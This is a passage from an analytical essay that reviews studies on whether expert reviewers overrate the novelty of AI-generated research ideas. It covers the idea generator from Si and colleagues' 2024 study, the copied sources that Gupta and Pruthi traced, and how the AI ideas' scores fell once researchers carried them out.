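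How much this helped the AI depends on how well the ranker predicted the reviewers' opinions, and it seems to have predicted them poorly. Si and colleagues asked language models to distinguish the ideas that reviewers had scored in the top quarter from those in the bottom quarter. The tournament's ranker was right 53.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Ideas hand-picked by an expert scored on average only 0.17 points higher for novelty than those the tournament picked. Selection from a large pool may therefore explain less of the gap than it first appears, although the ranker may have been better at removing the worst ideas from the full pool than at sorting the ones that remained.

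The study measured how novel each idea seemed on its own. The average reviewer read about four proposals, so could not have noticed that the system kept generating the same ideas. Someone who read all 4,000 seed ideas on a topic would have found few of the later ones novel.

Length is a simpler confounder. The AI proposals were about 32% longer, and extra detail can make an idea seem more distinctive even if the central method is the same. It can also give a reviewer more to criticise, so it isn't clear whether length raises or lowers scores. The mixed-effects model has no term for length. The researchers released all the review scores, and the word counts overlap widely (444 to 1,704 for human proposals and 706 to 1,745 for tournament proposals), so someone could check whether the gap persists among proposals of similar length.

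Reviewers also disagreed a good deal. The researchers repeatedly split them into two halves and measured how well the halves agreed on which ideas belonged in the top and bottom quarters. Agreement was 56.1%, compared with 50% expected by chance. On the same measure, reviewers of finished papers reached 66.0% at NeurIPS 2021 and 71.9% for language-model papers submitted to ICLR 2024.

For novelty, differences between reviewers accounted for about twice as much variance as differences between ideas. This has little effect on the comparison of group averages, but it has a large effect on any single idea's score. The highest-scoring AI idea averaged 8.33 for novelty. The variances imply that only about a quarter of the variation in such averages reflects the ideas themselves, so that idea's expected score from a new panel is about 6.3. Individual high scores cited as evidence of AI creativity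 therefore partly reflect the generosity of two or three reviewers.

### What the reviewers gave credit for

Overall scores correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but barely with feasibility (0.10). Novelty and excitement also correlated strongly with each other (0.72). New ideas may be more exciting, but the review form's definition of novelty included creativity and fresh insight, so a reviewer who found a proposal stimulating had a reason to raise its novelty score without finding it any more different from earlier work.

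There is good evidence that many reviewers judged more than the prose. In 80 of the 298 reviews, they linked to existing papers to dispute an idea's novelty. Si and colleagues also list vagueness first among the weaknesses of AI ideas in their analysis of the written comments. Two reviewers noticed missing details and did not fill them in themselves. One asked how to carry out the weighted sum in a step called "Constellation Formation", and the other declined to judge whether an idea was good enough for a conference because it was "too general and vague".

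Noticing a gap did not always lower the novelty score, though. The Linguistic Pivot Constellation proposal aims to improve translation from rare languages by adding text in related ones. In its worked example, the model translates a Sicilian proverb about smoke and fire using the same proverb in Italian, Neapolitan and Latin. A translator would not have those versions of an ordinary new sentence, and according to the proposal, the model can already translate the proverb without them. One reviewer asked where the text in the other languages would come from, but raised this under feasibility and gave the idea a 9 for novelty. The other two each gave it an 8.

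Those scores aren't necessarily wrong. The reviewers gave credit for using related languages as examples in a prompt, which the proposal does describe. But they judged the missing step separately, so the novelty score shows only that the outline seemed new to them. Across the whole study, the correlation between novelty and feasibility was −0.07, so doubts about feasibility seem to have had little influence on novelty scores.

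One reviewer came closer to over-reading in a comment on Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification. This method prompts a model for several solutions to a problem, has it evaluate how well they support one another, and treats strong mutual support as a sign of confidence. The reviewer noted the resemblance to self-consistency, an existing technique that compares the final answers of several attempts, but considered the proposal more general than earlier work "if the approach uses more advanced 'mutual support evaluation'", and gave it a 6. The reviewer also complained that the proposal did not explain how that evaluation worked. The experiment plan gives no detail beyond prompting the model for it. In the worked example, all three solutions give the same answer, so the simpler self-consistency technique would have done just as well.

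This reviewer stated the condition. Others may have imagined a better version of a method without saying so, and the comments can't show how often that happened.

Unfamiliarity with earlier work is easier to see. For Semantic Divergence Minimization, which rejects reasoning steps that drift from the original question, one reviewer who had "not seen similar work" gave an 8. Another gave a 4, citing two earlier papers on constrained text generation, and the third gave a 3 because versions of the method were already in common use. Temporal Dependency Unfolding, a method for generating code, received a 5, a 6 and a 10. The reviewer who gave the 10 praised the novelty of the problem, while the one who gave the 5 listed three earlier works with similar methods, so the two were partly scoring different things.

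Reviewers' unfamiliarity with earlier work also helped human ideas. One writer proposed splitting a question into smaller ones before searching for documents to answer it. A reviewer gave this a 6 for novelty, provided nobody had already combined the two techniques. Another gave it a 1 and linked to a paper they considered extremely similar. Unfamiliarity can explain a gap between AI and human scores only if it raised the AI scores more. That is plausible, because reviewers described the human ideas as closer to known techniques and common problems, which makes their sources easier to recognise. An old method is also harder to look up under an invented name, and one of the fully published AI proposals later turned out to match an earlier paper.

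The study included no decoys (ideas known to be unoriginal), so its scores don't measure how often reviewers would mistake an old idea for a new one. The researchers collected 50 human ideas but removed one because it essentially paraphrased the abstract of an existing paper. If they had kept it as a decoy and added a few similar ones from both humans and AI, they could have measured how often reviewers made this mistake.

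### Later tests with other models

*Personalising Idea Recommendation by Scientific Assistants* (Elaref, 2025) reused the 2024 generator with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Eight postdoctoral researchers each rated six AI ideas in their own field. The two ideas from the standard version averaged 5.69 out of 10 for novelty but only 4.31 for clarity. Versions that drew on the researcher's own publications did not score significantly differently on either measure. The researchers therefore found the ideas moderately novel but hard to understand, as would happen if they saw depth that was not there. The evidence is weak, because the sample was tiny and included no human ideas for comparison, and an unclear text can still contain a new idea.

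*Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) found a very different result. In a blind comparison, an expert judged 30 pairs, each containing a generated idea and a human idea already validated as novel. The expert chose the human idea every time and judged none of the generated ideas novel. Most of the pairs should have been difficult, because a strong LLM judge had got them wrong. But only one expert judged them, and the generated ideas came from a simple request for a novel idea in a given area, without the large pool and tournament used in the 2024 study. The human ideas also had to be novel to be included, whereas the 2024 study used whatever its writers submitted.

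Neither study repeats the original comparison with a newer model, the same kind of human writers and a similar panel. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had researchers carry out the original ideas, and the AI ideas' scores then fell.

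## Experts told to look for the sources of AI ideas

Reviewers in the 2024 comparison could look for earlier work but did not have to. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) told 13 experts to presume that AI-written research documents had copied existing work, and made finding the sources their main task. The experts often spent more than an hour on one document, compared with an average of 32 minutes for a review in 2024.

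Gupta and Pruthi produced 36 of the 50 documents with the idea generator from the 2024 study. Chenglei Si, that study's first author, helped them with code and answered their questions. Twelve experts selected these 36, each picking the three proposals closest to their own expertise from a set of five. The other 14 documents were previously published examples, four from the 2024 study and ten from The AI Scientist, a system that also runs experiments and drafts papers.

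The experts scored each document's similarity to existing work from 1 to 5. A 1 meant that the document was completely novel, and a 2 or 3 meant a weaker resemblance. A 4 meant that a significant part of the method came from existing work, and a 5 meant that the method matched existing work one to one. Gupta and Pruthi then asked the researchers whose papers had been named as sources to check the high scores. These researchers confirmed a score of 4 or 5 for 12 of the 50 documents (24%). Including unconfirmed scores, 18 documents (36%) had a 4 or 5. Only two received a 1.

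### A renamed method

One of the matches is Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification (SRUQ), the AI proposal that treats mutual support among several solutions as a sign of confidence. All three reviewers in 2024 gave it a 6 for novelty. Gupta and Pruthi traced it to Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, which had appeared more than a year earlier. The two methods correspond step by step:

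| SRUQ | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Generate several solutions to a problem | Generate several responses to a question |
| Ask the model how far each pair of solutions is consistent and mutually supportive | Calculate the similarity of each pair, from shared words or with a small model that judges whether one response implies the other |
| Build a "resonance graph", with solutions as points and support as the links between them | Build a "weighted adjacency matrix", with responses as points and similarity as the strength of the links |
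| Compute a "resonance score" from connectivity and centrality | Compute how strongly each response is connected to the others, or how far it lies from the centre |
| Convert the score into a calibrated uncertainty | Calibrate the score to match the probability of a correct answer |

An adjacency matrix is a standard way to write down a graph (a network of points and links), so the third row describes the same object twice. In the simplest version by Lin and colleagues, the confidence in one of m responses is

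confidence = (sum of its similarities to all m responses) / m.

Suppose a model gives five answers and every pair has a similarity of 0.9. Each answer has a similarity of 1 to itself, so its confidence is (1 + 4 × 0.9)/5, or 0.92. If every pair has a similarity of 0.1, the confidence falls to 0.28.

SRUQ differs in some details. It varies the prompts to get more diverse solutions, has the language model judge the pairs, and targets problems that take several steps of reasoning. It also suggests scoring the graph with PageRank, an algorithm best known for ranking web pages. This could make the method worse, because PageRank scores add up to 1 across a network. Five answers that support one another equally get 0.2 each, whether their support is strong or weak. PageRank can identify the best-supported answer, but it can't on its own produce the resonance score of 0.95 in the proposal's worked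 example.

The new name may have raised the novelty scores by making the source harder to find. One of Si and colleagues' 2024 reviewers searched but "couldn't find" earlier work with exactly the same idea, and identified the resonance graph and the use of its properties as the new part. A search for "resonance graph" is unlikely to lead to a paper that calls the same thing a weighted adjacency matrix. The other two reviewers noticed a resemblance to self-consistency, and one of them also mentioned SelfCheckGPT, another method based on comparing a model's answers, but none of the three named the closest earlier method.

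The proposal's account of earlier work may have misled them too. It lists existing approaches as softmax probabilities (the model's own numerical confidence), entropy measures and disagreement within an ensemble. It leaves out methods that compare the meanings of several answers, even though the proposal is one of these. A reviewer who trusted this summary would have thought that no such method existed, when Lin and colleagues had already developed one.

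A reader could also read too much into SRUQ's name. According to the proposal, human experts judge their uncertainty by how well their reasoning "resonates" with their broader knowledge and experience, but SRUQ only compares the model's solutions with one another.

Most of the error was probably unfamiliarity with the prior art, though, because the reviewers were right that the proposal had substance. Its core idea was clear and had already been shown to work. In one test by Lin and colleagues, keeping only the half of a model's trivia answers with the least uncertainty raised accuracy from 62% to around 90%.

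### Can software find the source?

Gupta and Pruthi also tested automated detection. They had GPT-4o write 480 proposals, each deliberately copying the idea of one existing paper, then asked language models to detect the copying. When given the source paper, the models detected it about 89% of the time. When they had to find the paper through Semantic Scholar, the rates were 51% and 69%. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, and OpenScholar, a system that answers questions from scientific papers, found none of the sources.

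The drop from 89% suggests that the main difficulty is finding the right paper among a great many. A model given that paper can usually recognise the copied idea. However, all 480 proposals were copies, so these figures don't show how often a model would wrongly flag an original proposal. A model that answered "copied" every time it saw a related paper would score 100%. Such errors are a real risk, since the 2024 study's novelty check wrongly rejected most of the new ideas in a later test.

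Retrieval has since improved, at least on an easier task. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which systems searched 100,000 papers for the sources of 200 fake ones. A language model had made each fake paper by merging two to four real ones. The best system searched with each sentence separately and placed 85.4% of the sources among its top ten results and 96.3% among its top 100. Another team's best system placed 67.1% in the top ten.

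A short proposal with a renamed method is probably harder to trace than the competition's fake papers. The organisers guaranteed that every source was in the collection, and they favoured fake papers that still contained recoverable traces of them. A full paper also gives a search system many more sentences to compare. One of the competition's baseline methods looked for matching numbers, since language models rarely change these when they paraphrase, but a proposal for a study nobody has run has no results to match.

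The papers that an idea generator retrieved are a much shorter list to check. One peer reviewer of Gupta and Pruthi's study objected that a system given papers will naturally produce ideas that resemble them. Gupta and Pruthi replied that the system was explicitly instructed not to copy or build on those papers, and that nearly all such systems retrieve literature.

Later evidence suggests that a few papers often have most of the influence on an idea. In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) gave models eight papers at a time. After a model had written an idea, they removed one paper at a time and measured how much the model's word predictions for that idea changed. For each of the idea's four parts (the motivation, core idea, approach and validation plan), the paper with the largest effect was the leading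 source. In 79.3% of ideas, the four parts had only one or two leading sources in total. This would happen about 10% of the time if each part's leading source were an independent random choice.

The order of the papers accounts for some of this concentration. Even after Wang and colleagues shuffled the papers, the first one given to the model had 21.7% to 34.5% of the measured influence. An equal share would be 12.5%. A paper can also influence an idea's wording without being copied. On average, supplying papers had only a modest effect on how novel an LLM judge rated the ideas, so retrieval may not be the main reason that AI ideas match earlier work.

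### The missing human documents

The study included no human-written documents, so it doesn't show whether 24% is unusually high. Human researchers also repeat earlier work, as one of the writers in the 2024 study did.

The rate of copying among human ideas matters a great deal for the 2024 result. Suppose that reviewers who knew the sources would have given every copied idea a 2 for novelty, and that copied ideas had originally received average scores. If 24% of the AI ideas were copies, their average would fall from 5.64 to 4.77, slightly below the human average of 4.84. But if 24% of the human ideas were also copies, the human average would fall to 4.16, and the AI ideas would still lead by about 0.6 points. Gupta and Pruthi's result therefore casts doubt on individual novelty scores, but it can't show that the gap between AI and human ideas was not real.

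After peer reviewers pointed out that the study had no control group, Gupta and Pruthi added a quick substitute, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet to extract plagiarism concerns from the reviews of 990 human papers submitted to four conferences in 2016 and 2017. The share of papers with concerns equivalent to a 4 or 5 ranged from 0.8% to 6.3%. But nobody had told those reviewers to presume copying, and most of them probably never looked for it. They were much closer to the 2024 reviewers, who missed the source of SRUQ, than to the experts in this study. A fair comparison would give human proposals to the same experts with the same instructions.

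The 24% is also imprecise. The 50 documents were not a random sample, and even if they had been, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 14% to 37%. Before the main study, the first author examined ten of the published examples and gave six of them a 4 or 5. The 24% includes these ten, with their scores adjusted after the source authors checked them. If all six stayed at 4 or above, they make up half of the 12 confirmed cases, and the rate among the other 40 documents is 15%.

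The experts probably also missed some sources. Only one expert examined each of the 36 new proposals, and a second might have known a source that the first did not. Gupta and Pruthi call the 24% a lower bound for this reason. That is fair if the confirmed matches are correct, which depends on how well the study guarded against false ones.

### False parallels

Someone who expects to find a source may see one that isn't there. Scholars of religion call this error parallelomania. Samuel Sandmel introduced the term to the field in 1961 to describe building theories of borrowing on superficial similarities between texts. The error fits the literal meaning of apophenia, seeing a connection between unrelated things, better than over-reading does. It leads a rater to give an idea too little credit, rather than too much as over-reading does.

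In signal detection terms, telling experts to presume copying shifts their criterion, so they need less resemblance to call an idea old. Searching gives them better evidence, which should improve their sensitivity. Gupta and Pruthi made both changes at once. Without documents already known to be copied or original, the results don't show how much each change contributed to the rise in reported matches.

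Gupta and Pruthi defended the instruction by comparing it to looking for bugs in software. People find more bugs when they assume that bugs exist, and others can then confirm each one objectively. The comparison supports a deliberate search, but it makes confirmation sound easier than it is. A programmer can often confirm a bug by running the program, whereas how similar two methods look depends on how much detail their descriptions include. Described broadly enough, SRUQ, self-consistency and the method by Lin and colleagues all generate several answers and compare them. SRUQ's match with the method by Lin and colleagues is convincing because it holds for each step, including the graph that one reviewer had singled out as new.

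The source authors were the main protection against false parallels. They often disagreed with the experts, even though they might have been quick to see their own work in a proposal. They lowered the score by one point in 33.3% of cases and by two or more in 22.2% (four scores). A score that drops by two or more points can't end above 3, so these four proposals could not count towards the 24%. The experts had evidently reported some parallels that the people who knew the sources best considered much weaker.

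This check could correct exaggerated matches but could not find missed ones, because nobody contacted authors whose papers the experts had overlooked. The source authors also judged a match that somebody had already proposed, which may have made it look more plausible.

One peer reviewer suggested including proposals known to be original. Gupta and Pruthi responded by offering to publish the two proposals that had received a score of 1. Those two can't be used to measure how often experts see parallels that aren't there, because the experts found no parallels in them. The study needed proposals that someone had established as original beforehand, and the experts should not have known which ones these were.

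### Ideas that join topics

AI ideas also resemble one another, which a search for the source of a single idea won't reveal. Gupta and Pruthi trained a simple classifier that could tell AI-written research titles from human ones on the same topics 94.2% of the time. With abstracts added, accuracy was 98.6% for text by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 97.6% for GPT-4o. The AI texts were also less varied, with a spread of 0.81 and 0.72 times that of the human texts. One objection is that the human texts came from many authors, while each AI set came from a single model. The classifier learned from labelled examples, so reviewers may not identify AI ideas as easily, but its accuracy suggests that blinding may fail if the original titles remain, as they did in 2024.

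In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) examined what AI-generated research ideas have in common. They took 11,683 published papers from machine learning and the natural sciences, and used a language model to identify the earlier papers that had probably inspired each one. Nine models then proposed new ideas from those earlier papers' titles and abstracts. The researchers also labelled why each idea was worth pursuing and what kind of method it used.

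The models' ideas were about making connections far more often than the human ideas were. Among the human ideas, 12.1% aimed to bridge separate literatures, methods or bodies of evidence, compared with 47.1% to 64.2% for the nine models. Synthesis was the main method in 5.1% of human ideas and 22.5% to 38.7% of the models' ideas. In a closer look at two models, "integrate" was the main action in 34.2% of their ideas and 2.35% of the human ones. Humans more often proposed to replace a component (9.13%, against 0.92%).

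The task gave models about six papers and asked for one coherent idea, which may have encouraged bridging. Chen and colleagues tried a more neutral prompt, which reduced bridging in one model and increased it in another, but that prompt still asked for one idea from a set of papers. The human ideas had also survived peer review, and ideas that researchers abandoned may have included more bridges.

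Experts may be especially likely to over-read ideas that join distant topics. This is a hypothesis, since Chen and colleagues did not ask experts to rate the ideas for novelty. Few raters know both fields, so a specialist in one may assume that the other supplies the missing mechanism, much as Eriksson's readers without mathematical training gave credit for an irrelevant equation. New combinations are also easy to produce. A list of 1,000 concepts contains 499,500 pairs, and many have no paper about them because nobody has had a reason to connect them. A search will find no prior art for such a pair, even if the proposal never explains how the two concepts are connected.

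Some of these bridges may be weaker than they sound. Chen and colleagues measured how evenly each idea resembled the earlier papers behind it. Ideas from the two models they examined resembled those papers less evenly than the human ideas did, even though the models' ideas were presented as bridges far more often. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that one or two papers usually dominate.

There is also evidence against the hypothesis. The automatic labeller flagged no more than 1.2% of ideas from most of the models as superficial combinations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly higher than the human papers for identifying a precise bottleneck. The earlier papers behind each idea were closely related, so many of the combinations may have been narrow enough for a single specialist to judge. Experts may also be harder on combinations than on other ideas. On Gupta and Pruthi's scale, a proposal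 assembled from pieces of existing work could receive a 4 for similarity, even if nobody had put those pieces together before.

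## The same ideas after they were carried out

A search for sources can catch an old idea, but not one that is too vague to match anything. Carrying out the idea is a more demanding test. In 2025, Si and colleagues did this with 43 of the ideas from the 2024 comparison, 19 by humans and 24 by the AI system. The AI ideas had scored higher for novelty as proposals, but they no longer did as finished projects.

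The 43 researchers who carried out the ideas had published an average of about 15 papers. Each named their preferred topics and received a random idea on one of them, without learning whether a person or an AI had written it. They had three months to run the experiments and write a paper of at least four pages. They spent an average of 103 hours on this, for $20 an hour and a $600 bonus. They could change details of the experiments, such as the datasets, but not the proposed method, and the organisers checked every change.

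A panel of 58 reviewers then judged the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from. They wrote 181 reviews, four or five per project, averaging 52.5 minutes each. The review form closely followed the one from 2024, and at least a dozen people served on both panels, so a different kind of reviewer is unlikely to explain the change in scores.

### The scores before and after

All scores are out of ten. Before execution, "effectiveness" was a prediction of how well the method would work, and afterwards it was a judgement of the results.

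| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Change | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |

Before execution, the AI ideas scored 5.78 for novelty and the human ideas scored 4.91. After execution, the AI ideas fell to 4.73, while the human ideas barely changed, at 4.90. The AI ideas therefore went from leading by 0.87 points to trailing by 0.17.

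The human lead of 0.17 on novelty is not significant when each idea counts once (p = 0.59). The data are consistent with a true human lead of up to about 0.8 points or an AI lead of up to about 0.5. The human leads on the other three measures are larger but also not significant. When each review counts separately, the human ideas score significantly higher on excitement, effectiveness and overall quality, but not on novelty.

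The evidence is stronger that scores fell further for the AI ideas than for the human ones. Comparing each idea with its own earlier score removes much of the variation between good and bad ideas, and the AI ideas' larger drop is significant for novelty (p = 0.025) and for the other three measures (p = 0.004 or lower). The size of the difference is still uncertain. For novelty, the p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 1.9 points.

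### What the first reviewers had assumed

A proposal has no results, so a reviewer has to imagine some. One AI proposal, Conceptual Pivot Prompting, aimed to reduce social bias in language models. A reviewer in 2024 found its prospects hard to predict and wrote, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". Another reviewer thought Adaptive Confidence-Guided Prompting exciting enough to publish "if the experiments show significant improvements". The numerical scores don't record these conditions, so anyone who later averages the scores treats them as unconditional.

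The human proposals had no results either, so this habit can explain the AI lead only if reviewers were more optimistic about the AI ideas, and they were. They predicted an average effectiveness of 4.83 for the human ideas, and the finished projects scored 4.78. For the AI ideas they predicted 6.00, but the projects scored 4.13. On the form used after execution, a 6 means noticeable improvements over existing methods in some tests, a 5 means mixed results, and a 3 means the method is mostly no better than existing ones.

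This is the most direct evidence so far that expert raters filled gaps in AI ideas with something better than what was there. The evidence is clearest for effectiveness, which the raters had to guess. It is harder to establish whether they did the same when they judged novelty.

A reader could have found weaknesses in Conceptual Pivot Prompting without running it. The method prompts a language model to consider analogies from unrelated fields before it answers a question about a person. In the proposal's worked example, the model must guess the occupation of Sarah, who is 35, loves working with children and has a degree in education. The ordinary answer is "teacher". After an analogy about fish on a coral reef, the model also suggests paediatric nurse, museum curator and three other jobs. The proposal presents this as a way that the method may reduce gender stereotyping, but "teacher" would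 also be the best guess for a man with the same description.

The researcher who carried out the idea wrote 14 analogies, about subjects such as basketball and jazz, and put them before the questions. In a test where models predicted occupations, no single analogy worked best for all five models, and some analogies increased bias in four of them. In a second test, adding many analogies at once made GPT-4o favour the opposite of each stereotype. The project scored 4.5 for effectiveness, compared with a predicted 6.0, while its novelty score fell only from 6.0 to 5.5.

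Sometimes the missing part was the method itself. Differential Confidence Mapping, another AI proposal, was supposed to correct a language model's confidence in its answers. The model compares pairs of questions and picks the one it is more confident of answering, and a program turns these choices into a map. The crucial step is using the map to correct the model's confidence in a new answer. For this step, the proposal includes the instruction to "develop a method" and suggests adjusting the confidence according to nearby questions on the map, but it gives no formula.

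The researcher therefore had to write one:

corrected confidence = stated confidence − e^(−αd)

Here d is the distance from the new question to the nearest question on the map, and α is a constant, which the researcher set to about 1,000. If d is zero, the formula subtracts 1, the entire confidence scale. If d is 0.01, it subtracts less than 0.0001. The formula therefore makes almost no correction unless the new question is extremely close to one on the map. At its best setting, the method matched a standard correction in accuracy and in the average error of its probabilities, and it was better at choosing which questions to leave unanswered.

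Reviewers gave this project 2.3 for effectiveness, against a predicted 5.0, but its novelty score rose from 6.0 to 6.3. The second panel did not see the gap in the proposal because they rated a paper in which a human researcher had already supplied the missing step. The rule against changing methods could not prevent this, since adding a missing formula does not change anything in the proposal.

One participant found an idea so vague that they had to invent details of the method. Si and colleagues stopped that project and excluded it from the results. This was a reasonable way to keep the comparison fair, but it also removed a possible example of over-reading.

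The AI proposals were vaguer in some respects but not in others. The researchers added or changed the wording of prompts 13 times for the 19 human ideas and only 7 times for the 24 AI ideas. They changed datasets and measures of success more often for the AI ideas, 31 times compared with 16 for the human ideas. One researcher found that a dataset named in an AI proposal did not exist, and another AI proposal named two datasets that lacked the information its experiments needed. A reviewer might reasonably have taken those names as signs of a well-prepared plan.

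### Did poor results lower the novelty scores?

A reviewer who has just read disappointing results may mark down everything about a project, including its novelty, even though a method can fail and still be new. Psychologists call this a halo effect. If it was strong here, the fall in novelty scores would reflect the results and would not mean that the first reviewers had overestimated how new the ideas were.

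After execution, novelty and effectiveness scores were weakly correlated (0.29). Given the spread of the two scores, a project that scored one point lower on effectiveness typically scored about a quarter of a point lower on novelty. The AI ideas fell 1.83 points more than the human ideas on effectiveness and 1.04 points more on novelty. A halo effect of this strength would account for about 0.45 points of the extra fall in novelty.

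The changes in the two scores were more closely correlated, at 0.43. If the changes varied by similar amounts, the halo could account for up to about 0.8 points. Both estimates are probably too high because they assume that the results caused the whole correlation. A lenient reviewer would also raise both scores, and a weak idea may be neither new nor effective.

The same effect may have operated before execution, when reviewers expected the AI ideas to work better than the human ones by 1.17 points. At a quarter of a point of novelty for each point of effectiveness, those expectations would have added about 0.3 points to the AI lead in novelty. After execution, the AI ideas were 0.66 points behind on effectiveness, which would have lowered their novelty score by about 0.16 points, almost exactly the amount by which they trailed on novelty. On this rough calculation, most of the halo came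 from results that reviewers had imagined. Crediting an idea for imagined results is a form of over-reading, so that part of the halo is not an alternative explanation.

Poor results do not explain every drop in novelty scores. Differential Confidence Mapping is one example. Another is a human idea that had a language model answer a question in several languages and abstain if its answers disagreed. Its effectiveness score was higher than predicted (5.8 compared with 5.0), but its novelty score fell from 6.5 to 4.4.

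These projects are among eight that Si and colleagues selected at random and published in full. The five AI ideas in that group lost an average of only 0.12 points for novelty, so the other 19 must have lost an average of about 1.3. A reader who read only the published examples would hardly notice the effect.

### Other explanations

The second panel could count anything published before December 2024 as earlier work, which gave it a few more months of papers than the first panel had. The finished papers also cited related research, which helped the panel find earlier work. The paper on answering in several languages, for example, cited a 2024 study that had already used a model's knowledge of other languages to decide when the model should decline to answer. This may be why the paper's novelty score fell so far.

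Newer papers and better citations would also lower the scores of human ideas, but on average those did not fall. This explanation works only if the AI ideas had more undiscovered sources. That is possible, but Gupta and Pruthi did not search for sources of human ideas, so their search cannot confirm it.

Citations in the finished papers were also not fully reliable. The method of Lin, Trivedi and Sun closely matched another of the AI proposals from 2024. The paper on Differential Confidence Mapping mentions them but lists their work under the title of a different method, SelfCheckGPT.

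Six AI ideas called for people to judge a language model's output, which reviewers had liked, but the researchers used automatic evaluation instead to save time and money. None of the human ideas lost a human evaluation. For an idea called Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting, one reviewer in 2024 had thought that analysis with native speakers "could be a major contribution". After execution, another reviewer complained that without manual evaluation it was hard to tell whether the outputs had improved. The proposal did include native speakers, so the first reviewer had not read too much into it, but had given credit for a study that was too expensive to run. Leaving out all six ideas does not change the result. The remaining AI ideas lost 1.11 points for novelty, slightly more than the full set.

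Stricter reviewing also seems insufficient to explain why the AI ideas' scores fell further. After execution, reviewers commented much more on missing comparisons, poorly chosen measures and heavy computing requirements, which probably explains why even the human ideas fell by 0.63 points overall. But reviewers applied the same standards to both groups, so those standards can explain the larger fall only if the AI ideas had more hidden faults.

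The researchers may have executed the AI ideas less well. They spent an average of 94 hours on each AI idea and 113 on each human one, and the AI projects scored lower for technical soundness (4.73 compared with 5.38). But reviewers gave both groups an average of 3.58 out of 5 for code quality and almost identical scores for faithfulness to the original proposal. The researchers who worked on AI ideas also reported knowing their topics slightly better. Random assignment makes a large difference in ability between the groups unlikely, although it can't rule one out with 43 people.

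Prejudice against AI could have affected the scores if the reviewers recognised which ideas came from a machine. The projects published in full kept their original titles, and Gupta and Pruthi's classifier could usually identify AI ideas from titles alone. Two of those papers give the source of the idea in their acknowledgements, but the researchers had received the ideas anonymously, so they probably added these lines after the reviews. The equal scores for code are evidence against a general prejudice, but nobody tested whether this panel could tell AI ideas from human ones.

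The organisers assigned ideas at random within topics. If they had chosen the highest-scoring ideas to carry out, regression to the mean would be a serious problem. The average scores confirm that the selection was fairly typical. The executed AI ideas had averaged 5.78 for novelty in 2024, compared with 5.64 and 5.81 for the two complete sets of AI ideas. The executed human ideas had averaged 4.91, compared with 4.84 for all the human ideas. Even if every executed AI idea had come from the set with the lower average, regression to that average would explain a fall of at most 0.14 points.

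Si and colleagues selected the AI ideas from a larger pool before any reviewer scored them, so that selection does not matter here. Any luck in it would have affected which ideas reached the reviewers, but would not have made the reviewers' own errors more likely to be favourable.

Luck with reviewers can still raise a whole group's scores. The significance test allows for this, and the p-value of 0.025 makes luck unlikely to explain the entire difference, though it may explain part of it. No new reviewers scored the original proposals to check. The second panel read an outline of each original idea, but only to judge how faithfully the researcher had followed it.

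*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which represents the reasoning in research papers as graphs, summarises the study as locating the gap "in the ideas and the judge". That is fair, but a problem with the ideas has different implications from a problem with the judge. If the AI ideas had faults that nobody could have seen in a proposal, the first reviewers made a reasonable guess that turned out to be wrong. If the faults were visible, as in the example about Sarah, the reviewers read too generously. The study contains cases of both, and its scores do not show which was more common.

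Execution also changed who wrote the text that reviewers read. In 2024, reviewers read AI proposals written by a language model, but in 2025 they read papers that human researchers had written about both kinds of idea. If fluent or elaborate AI prose had raised the earlier novelty scores, that advantage would have shrunk even without any experiments. This would still be over-reading, but caused by the writing style rather than by results the reviewers imagined. Having the same researchers rewrite the proposals before running any experiments would have shown how much of the fall in scores came from the change of author.

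### Individual scores before and after

Si and colleagues found little sign that the ideas with the highest scores before execution also tended to score well afterwards. We would expect them to if ideation scores were a good guide to which projects are worth running. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect positive linear relationship between scores before and after execution, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

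| Measure | Correlation, human ideas | Correlation, AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| Excitement | 0.21 | −0.32 |
| Effectiveness | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Overall | 0.16 | −0.09 |

The reviewers predicted the average effectiveness of the human ideas almost exactly, but they could not tell which of those ideas would work. With the AI ideas, they got the average wrong too.

None of these correlations is reliably different from zero. To be significant, a correlation must be stronger than about ±0.4 with 24 ideas, or about ±0.46 with 19. The negative correlation for excitement in AI ideas is therefore weak evidence that the most exciting proposals made worse projects, and there is no evidence in these results that they made better ones.

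Disagreement between reviewers also limits how high the correlations could be. In 2024, only about a quarter of the variation in ideas' average novelty scores reflected differences between the ideas. If the second panel disagreed to a similar extent, the expected correlation for novelty would be about 0.3 even if execution had changed nothing. The observed values are lower, but samples this small can't reliably distinguish 0.3 from zero. The low correlations therefore don't prove that execution transformed the ideas, and are a better argument against relying on two or three reviewers to decide which proposal deserves 100 hours of work.

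### How far the result extends

All the ideas were about prompting, where researchers can test a method against established alternatives on standard benchmarks within weeks, so they quickly find out if an idea is weak. In a field where experiments take years or the results are harder to interpret, reviewers might keep their first impression for much longer. It may also be unusually easy to make a prompting method sound original, since a new name and a new sequence of instructions can be enough.

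The AI ideas also came from a single, now outdated model. Newer models may propose methods that work better, or merely write more persuasive proposals, and the study can't show which. The 1.05-point fall should not serve as a standard correction for AI novelty scores.

The sample also shrank because 23 of the 66 people who began did not finish, nearly all for personal reasons. If people were more likely to give up on poor ideas, the finished projects would be better than average, and this could have affected one group more than the other. The 43 completed projects took about 4,400 hours in total. More recent studies have reduced that effort by having AI agents carry out the ideas.

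## AI ideas scored by measured results in 2026

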